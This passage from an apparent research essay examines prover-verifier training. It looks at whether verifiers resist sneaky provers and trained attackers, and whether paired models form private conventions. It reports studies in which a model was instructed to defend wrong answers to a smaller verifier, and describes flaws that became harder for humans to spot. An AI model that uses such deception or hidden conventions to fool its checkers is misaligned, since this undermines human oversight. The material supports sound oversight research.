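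A verifier could fail in the same way, by learning to catch only the particular misreadings in its training data. The comparison has limits, because a Go attacker makes many moves and can consult KataGo's network before each one, while a prover submits a single solution. KataGo also carried its weights from round to round. But text gives an attacker many more options than Go, which the team chose partly because its few legal moves and exact result should favour defence.

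The study also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. If the same is true of provers and verifiers, a team that wants a more robust verifier should probably use most of its compute to find new ways to fool it.

### Best-of-n with balanced solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also tested their verifiers without training an attacker, by measuring how often the solution a verifier picked from n candidates was correct. In the ordinary version of this test, the score depends on the prover's skill as well as the verifier's. If 90% of the prover's solutions are correct, a verifier that picks at random will be right 90% of the time.

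To remove this effect, they gave the verifier n/2 correct and n/2 incorrect solutions to each problem, so a random choice is right half the time for any n. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem from the helpful prover and kept only problems with enough solutions of both kinds.

Larger values of n reveal rare mistakes. Suppose a verifier ranks every correct solution above 95% of incorrect ones, but below the other 5%. With n = 2, there is one incorrect solution, and the verifier chooses correctly 95% of the time. With n = 32, there are 16 incorrect solutions, and it chooses correctly only if none of them belongs to that 5%. The chance of this is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

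Balanced best-of-n accuracy rose over the rounds. However, Kirchner and colleagues paired each verifier with the helpful prover from its own round, so the rise may reflect better verifiers or later provers whose mistakes were easier to detect. The set of usable problems can also change between rounds, because a more accurate prover leaves fewer problems with enough incorrect solutions.

These pairings are partly new to the verifier, which finished training before that round's prover began. But the prover trained for the whole round to raise that verifier's scores. Testing every verifier on the same set of solutions would separate the two explanations.

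A rise in balanced best-of-n accuracy isn't enough to show that verifiers have become more robust. This accuracy also rose in the score-only game, but the verifiers there did not consistently become more robust to the SRC and CGC attackers.

### People as judges

The human study tests the prover with judges who took no part in the training, so a private convention between the prover and the verifier should not help these judges.

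For each test problem, the team took at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover. The provers were the helpful prover at the end of each round, the original prover, and the correctness-only prover at two points in its training. The 75 contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They received randomly chosen solutions, balanced between correct and incorrect for each prover, so someone who accepted everything would be right about half the time.

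The contractors got no feedback on whether their judgements were right, and each worked for at most four hours, which limited the effects of practice and fatigue. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance. This probably raised average accuracy a little but should not have favoured any one prover, since everyone saw solutions from every prover. The study collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

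Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This made up for an earlier loss of legibility, but it did not make the solutions easier to judge than the original prover's. By the end, people judged both provers' solutions about equally accurately, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

This is good evidence that the prover had not simply adapted to one verifier. The verifier in this run was the smaller size, which new attackers could still fool until round 4, so a verifier apparently does not have to be fully sound to train a prover whose work people can check.

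The evidence on co-adaptation is still limited. The study did not test the verifier, which could have relied heavily on tells even as the prover's solutions became clearer. The study also can rule out a convention that only the verifier understands, but not one that people can pick up too. For instance, if the helpful prover wrote more vaguely when it was likely to be wrong, people could learn to reject its vague solutions, and would then do worse with a prover that stated its mistakes confidently.

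The incorrect solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. The result for deliberate flaws comes from the ten-person pilot that also tested the score-only game with humans. Participants had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions was fairly high but fell over the rounds. Fatigue could explain the fall, though practice would have raised accuracy.

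Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the solutions. In later rounds, the average rating of the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions rose, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This suggests that GPT-4 could still find the flaws but that they became confined to one place, which fits the idea that they became harder for people to find. Together with the pilot, this is moderate evidence that the sneaky prover's tricks work on judges other than its own verifier, though a larger study with a random order would be much more convincing.

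### Programs from stronger models

A verifier may also have to judge solutions from models that are more capable than any it trained with. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested this in *Aletheia* for verifiers that judge computer programs without running them. The verifier sees two to five programs for the same competition problem, reasons about them, and must pick the one that passes all the tests. All the programs it compares at one time come from the same model, so it can't find the right one by recognising which model wrote it.

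The verifiers trained on programs written by weaker models, where every wrong program failed at least half of its tests. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They tested the verifiers on programs written by stronger models, on wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of their tests, and on programs edited to make wrong ones look better and correct ones look worse. This table shows how often the best verifier of each size picked the correct program. Random guessing would be right 32.1% of the time.

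| Verifier size | Held-out programs | Stronger authors | Nearly correct programs | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

In *Aletheia*, verifiers scored about five percentage points lower on average when stronger models wrote the programs, and the largest verifier scored 21 points lower on nearly correct programs. The stronger models' wrong programs still had to fail at least half of their tests. Without that control, stronger models also tend to make subtler mistakes, which seem to cause most of the difficulty. This helps to explain the much bigger drop in *Variation in Verification* when a verifier moved from a weak model's wrong maths solutions to a stronger model's.

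Longer reasoning made the largest verifier more robust. When its training allowed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), misleading edits lowered its accuracy by 15 points, from 73.2% to 58.1%. With about 16,000 tokens, they lowered it by only 4 points. The smallest verifier did slightly worse than chance on the edited programs with the shorter limit. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers gave a score without reasoning first, so they may have lacked this protection.

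These results are encouraging for new authors, but they don't show how well the verifiers would perform against a trained attacker. The edits were fixed in advance, and no model learned from the verifier's mistakes. KataGo, a Go program, also learned easily to resist fixed attacks. The stronger authors came from the same four model families as the weaker ones, so their style may have been familiar to the verifiers. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also say they lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds.

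### Provers with instructions to deceive

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested deception between two models that had not trained together. They gave the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct answer to each of 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond and told it to choose a wrong answer and defend it. They did not tell the verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, about the deception. The verifier could challenge the prover for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer.

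The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 cases, or 6.1%. In a second version, the prover was instructed to keep up a convincing defence and also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. The verifier then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

A verifier that rejects most answers will accept few wrong ones, so its acceptance rate for correct answers matters too. In separate runs on the same questions, where the prover answered honestly, the verifier accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers (67%) without the prover changing them. It also accepted 7 of 47 incorrect first answers (15%). It accepted honest mistakes at a higher rate than deliberate lies, perhaps partly because honest mistakes tend to occur on hard questions, while the deceptive prover also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones. The 15% figure is also uncertain because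 it is based on only 47 mistakes.

The verifier did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. With an honest prover, it accepted 32% of incorrect first answers unchanged and only 25% of correct ones, so its acceptance gave no useful evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better on the same questions, accepting 37% of incorrect first answers and 73% of correct ones. The fool rates of 6.1% and 9.1% therefore probably depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

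These results also come from a prover that was given instructions but not trained against the verifier. Zhang and colleagues note that two deceptive strategies cannot represent every prover that adapts to the verifier. Reinforcement learning against Haiku's verdicts would train a prover to use the arguments Haiku tends to accept, and would probably raise the fool rate.

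## How to design a cross-model test and read its results

Tests with new attackers and human judges can show that a prover or a verifier works with an unfamiliar partner. To measure how much a model depends on the partner it trained with, researchers need to compare its results with that partner and with others. They can run the same training procedure several times, freeze the resulting models, and test every prover with every verifier. In a table with provers in rows and verifiers in columns, the pairs that trained together lie on the diagonal. If the models have learned the task and not just adapted to each other, scores off the diagonal should be similar to those on it.

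### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues used such tables to measure how far game-playing agents overfit the partners they learn with. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and recorded each pairing's average total reward over 100 episodes. If D is the mean of the diagonal cells and O is the mean of the others, the proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D

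They called the effect joint-policy correlation and tested for it in three games. In laser tag, agents with a limited view score by hitting each other with a beam. In gathering, each agent collects apples. In pathfinding, the agents score when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained pairs (D) | Mixed pairs (O) | Loss | Loss after training against a mixture of partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
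| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% | none |

(These percentages follow from the printed means. For the middle map, the paper itself prints 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match its means.)

The last column comes from the parallel version of PSRO, which trains each agent against a population of partners. The loss shrank mainly because the mixed pairs improved. On the largest map, their reward rose from 5.71 to 15.90. A loss can also shrink because the trained pairs get worse, but their reward fell only slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72. A few levels of partners gave most of the benefit. The loss on that map was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten.

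Lanctot and colleagues think gathering and pathfinding showed almost no loss because those games don't require coordination. A small loss can therefore mean that the task left little room for private habits, and the same agents might still develop them on other tasks. This matters for school maths because, as Kirchner and colleagues note, its solutions are quite standardised.

### Precedents in simulated evolution and image generation

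Researchers who evolve competing programs had already faced the problem that a program's score against its current opponents is a poor measure of progress, because the opponents are changing too. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from every earlier generation, and plotting the results as a grid of shaded cells. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, since older opponents are easier to beat, while regular cycling should produce diagonal bands.

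Real plots are harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, looked at 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed none, ten had an irregular tartan pattern, and none had regular bands. They then evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and found that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce the tartan pattern. They recommend adding a problem-specific analysis, such as a record of when each population mostly played a given move. For provers, the equivalent would be a count of arithmetic slips, misreadings and missing steps in each round.

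A closer precedent comes from image generation, where a generative adversarial network trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks* (Im, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) compared two such pairs by exchanging their discriminators. The generator that fooled the other pair's discriminator more often won, but only if the two discriminators had about the same error rate on a common set of real test images. Otherwise the result was a tie, since one discriminator might have overfitted more. *Generative Adversarial Parallelization*, published later that year, made the exchange part of training by running several pairs at once and randomly swapping partners at regular intervals, which should make it harder for a pair to keep a private convention.

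Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) extended the swap into a tournament in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They saved 20 checkpoints of each generator and discriminator and paired them within and across training runs. Every discriminator judged real images as well as generated ones, because a discriminator that called everything fake would otherwise win every match. A prover-verifier test likewise needs correct solutions, so that a verifier can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

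The discriminators ranked unfamiliar generators sensibly, including one that had never trained against a discriminator. They did less well on distorted real images. They gave an extremely low rating to an image with slight noise, but rated one completely covered with black rectangles only a little lower than one that had been lightened. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the discriminators had become sensitive to noise because generators produce it early in training, but had no clear explanation for the rating of the covered image.

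They also found that the newest discriminator is not always the best judge. In a toy task, discriminators stopped giving useful judgements once their own generator was nearly perfect, but discriminators trained against ten past generators could still judge old generators.

Olsson and colleagues summarised each tournament with one skill rating per model, as in chess, which let them skip many of the pairings. This method is convenient for ranking models but unsuitable for detecting co-adaptation, the extra success a pair has beyond what the two models' separate ratings would predict. Measuring co-adaptation requires results for the individual pairings.

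### Two tables for provers and verifiers

Total reward would be a poor measure here, because the sneaky prover gains from the verifier's mistakes. For games in which the players have different roles, Lanctot and colleagues recommend a separate table and a separate loss for each player. The natural choice for a prover-verifier game is a table for completeness and a table for soundness:

- C(i, j) is the share of helpful prover i's correct solutions that verifier j accepts.
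- F(i, j) is the share of sneaky prover i's incorrect solutions that verifier j accepts.

For C, the proportional drop from the diagonal to the other cells still works. For F, the difference in percentage points is better, because false acceptance on the diagonal may be close to zero. A rise from 0.5% to 2% is a fourfold increase but adds only 15 errors per 1,000 incorrect solutions.

The order of training affects how to interpret the diagonal. Kirchner and colleagues end each round with the prover, so the last sneaky prover has just been trained to fool the verifier it is paired with. False acceptance will therefore be high on the diagonal, and it will probably be lower with other verifiers, which the prover has not trained against. Testing whether verifiers overfit their provers requires training one more verifier in each run, on solutions from that run's final provers, and adding it to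 the table. Kim and Lee already end their rounds with this verifier training.

### An example with two runs

Suppose a team trains two runs, A and B, with identical settings except for the random seed, and each run ends with a verifier phase. The numbers in this example are invented. The first table shows how often the verifiers accept correct solutions written by the helpful provers.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
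|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover A | 92% | 71% |
| Helpful prover B | 75% | 90% |

The diagonal mean is 91% and the mean of the other two cells is 73%, so the relative drop is 18/91, or about 20%. The second table shows how often verifiers accept incorrect solutions from the sneaky provers.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaky prover A | 6% | 24% |
| Sneaky prover B | 30% | 8% |

Here the diagonal mean is 7% and the off-diagonal mean is 27%, a rise of 20 points. On equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the verifiers correctly judge 92% of solutions from their own provers and 73% from the other run's. A difference in strictness cannot explain the drop, because each verifier accepts fewer of the other run's correct solutions and more of its incorrect ones.

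Other combinations would point to other problems:

| Correct solutions accepted, other runs | Incorrect solutions accepted, other runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fewer | about the same | the helpful prover writes in a way that suits its own verifier |
| about the same | more | the verifier has learned its own sneaky prover's tells or usual errors |
| fewer | more | both models rely on habits particular to their run |
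| fewer | fewer | the verifier distrusts unfamiliar writing of any kind |
| about the same | about the same | the runs have no private habits, though they may share weaknesses |

Either model could cause the first pattern. Prover A's solutions might be hard for any verifier except verifier A to follow, or they might be clear and verifier B might reject them because of their style. People, or a verifier from neither run, can settle this by judging the same solutions. If they readily accept prover A's correct solutions, verifier B is the cause.

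### What each kind of partner tests

Tests against **other rounds of the same run** reveal forgetting and cycling. A verifier that has forgotten will catch recent sneaky provers and miss old ones. If it is cycling, catches and misses will alternate across the rounds. In the earlier example, a small verifier can check for only one of three kinds of error and trains only on the latest prover. In round 5 it would catch the provers of rounds 1 and 4 and miss those of rounds 2 and 3. Four or five rounds are too few to establish a regular cycle, so the count of error types is especially useful here. Even a verifier that beats all its past provers may lose to a new one, as the Go experiments showed.

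The best test for private conventions is to exchange partners between runs that differ only in random seed, because the task, models and settings are the same. Similar accuracy across seeds is not enough, since two pairs can do equally well with different conventions. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026), which trains a verifier together with a code generator, reports two independent runs at each of two model sizes. Average scores differed between runs by 0.61 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.35 points at 14 billion. This suggests the method is reliable, but only exchanging partners would show whether the pairs had learned different conventions.

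Pairing provers and verifiers from runs with different random seeds is a weaker test for language models than for Lanctot and colleagues' agents. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights may drift towards using the same phrase as a convention, because the pretrained model already favoured it. Scores would then not drop when the pairs are swapped across runs, even though the verifiers relied on the phrase.

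Pairing models from different families addresses this, and it can also expose errors that one family tends to miss. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that independently trained models, even frontier ones, make different enough mistakes that their agreement is a useful sign that an answer is right. But models from different families also differ in ability, style and much else, so a drop across families is harder to attribute to co-adaptation.

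Using a verifier from a different model family also does not always make a visible difference. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a verifier scores a tool-using agent's programs before they run, and the agent repairs them. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 86.1% over three trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as verifier and 85.2% over ten trials with GPT-4.1 itself as verifier. These rates are statistically indistinguishable. *RubricRefine* draws no further conclusion from this single pairing and says that finding correlated errors would require testing a full grid of generators and verifiers.

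Running the test on other tasks can show whether the verifier's checking carries over to new material. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one dataset, so this is unknown for their models. Every cell of the table will probably get worse on a harder task, so only a widening gap between the diagonal and the other cells would suggest that the pairs had been relying on each other.

### What can distort the table

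A verifier accepts a solution if its score passes a threshold, but separately trained verifiers may use different scales. Setting every threshold to zero does not solve this, because the penalty in Kirchner and colleagues' loss centres a verifier's scores on the solutions it trained with. Zero therefore means roughly "average for this run's provers". Choosing each threshold on solutions from the verifier's own provers has the same flaw and gives the diagonal an advantage.

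It is better to set every verifier's threshold on the same set of solutions, for example from the original prover, so that each verifier accepts the same share of correct ones. This set serves the same purpose as Im and colleagues' common test images. Another option is to avoid thresholds and count how often a verifier scores a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem. Ideally, both solutions come from the same prover in the same role, so that recognising their source doesn't help.

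Provers also differ in strength. Suppose every verifier accepts prover A's correct solutions 20 points more often than prover B's, and verifier A is 10 points more lenient than verifier B:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover A | 80% | 70% |
| Helpful prover B | 60% | 50% |

Prover A's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 70% with the other verifier, but prover B's rises, so the mean is 65% with either their own verifiers or the other ones. Someone who tested only prover A might mistake the fall for co-adaptation. Differences of this kind cancel out in a complete square table, but not if some cells are missing, and only partly when rates are close to 0% or 100%.

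Differences between rows can be large. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a second model's reaction to an answer predicts whether the answer is right. With one measure of that reaction, the ROC AUC was 0.81 to 0.88 for answers by OLMo-7B, depending on the second model, but only 0.63 and 0.67 for answers by Qwen-7B. With another measure, the averages for the two generators were almost equal, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of partner.

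A stronger prover also solves harder problems, and its correct solutions may be harder to check just because the problems are harder. The comparison should therefore use only problems for which every prover in the table has a suitable solution.

Low false acceptance off the diagonal is the easiest result to misread. The sneaky prover from run B learned tricks that work on run B's verifiers. If verifier A rejects them, it may be sound or may have different weaknesses that prover B was not trained to exploit. The highest false acceptance rate that any prover has achieved against a verifier is a lower bound on how often that verifier can be fooled, so each table needs an extra row for new attackers, one trained against each verifier.

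Testing each fresh attacker on the verifiers it did not train against can also help identify the source of a weakness. If an attack on verifier A also works on B, the two probably share a weakness that comes from the training method or the original model. If it works only on A, the weakness is particular to A's training run.

### No published table across seeds or families

A search of a preprint server, limited to two queries for work from 2025 onwards, found no prover-verifier study that reports such a table across random seeds or model families, but it may have missed one.

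None of the main studies runs a full cross-model test, though some come close. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers, but in their best-of-n tests they paired each verifier only with the helpful prover from its own round. Kim and Lee used only one combination of model families. *RubricRefine* and *Cross-Model Disagreement* pair models from different families, but neither concerns models trained against each other. It is therefore unknown how much of a verifier's measured skill depends on the provers it was trained against.

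### The smallest useful experiment

Kim and Lee's translator game is a good place to start because the code is public, the models have only 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and training uses only 16,000 problems. The design also removes one of the confounds if every run uses the same stored answers from the same frozen solver, because the faithful translators will then have correct solutions to almost exactly the same problems, about 580 of the 1,024 in the test set.

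A statistical test needs at least four runs. Four provers can be matched with four verifiers in 24 ways, so if training together made no difference, the true matching would have a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of producing the highest average acceptance of correct solutions. The chance is 1 in 2 with two runs and 1 in 6 with three. The same test applies to the second table, where the true matching should have the lowest false acceptance.

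The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train four runs with different seeds for four rounds each, ending with the verifier. Fix the number of steps in advance, or choose checkpoints with a verifier that will not appear in the tables.
2. Set each verifier's threshold so that it accepts 80% of the correct solutions from the untrained translator, on problems set aside for this purpose.
3. Fill in the 16 cells of both tables, using the same test problems throughout.
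4. Train a fresh attacker against each final verifier, and test all four attackers on all four verifiers.
5. As a check on the test itself, add a different closing phrase to each run's faithful solutions, retrain only the final verifiers on the altered solutions, and fill in the tables again.

Training takes most of the compute. With 500 solutions of each kind from each run, filling both tables takes only 16,000 verifier scores, and a false acceptance rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

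The planted phrases in step 5 create a known private convention, so the second set of tables should show a clear drop in the acceptance of correct solutions. If it doesn't, the test is not sensitive enough, and the lack of a drop in the first set is only weak evidence against a private convention there.

The strongest evidence for co-adaptation would be that the true matching comes out best in both original tables, by a margin similar to the one the planted phrases produce. That margin should then shrink when the cause is removed, either by having a neutral model rewrite all the solutions in one style and retraining the verifiers on the rewritten solutions, or by exchanging verifiers between runs during training.

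Small differences in both tables, together with a large effect from the planted phrases, would be evidence against private conventions. If the fresh attackers then fool all four verifiers, the verifiers are unsound even though the runs have no private conventions. If each attacker fools only its own target, the verifiers have individual weaknesses that the provers had not yet found.

A flat result would apply less to Kirchner and colleagues' original game, because a faithful translator has to keep the solver's wrong answers, so knowing who wrote a solution says less about whether it is correct. A sensible next step would be to use a different model family for the verifier in two of the four runs, since all four would otherwise start from the same weights and could have settled on the same convention.
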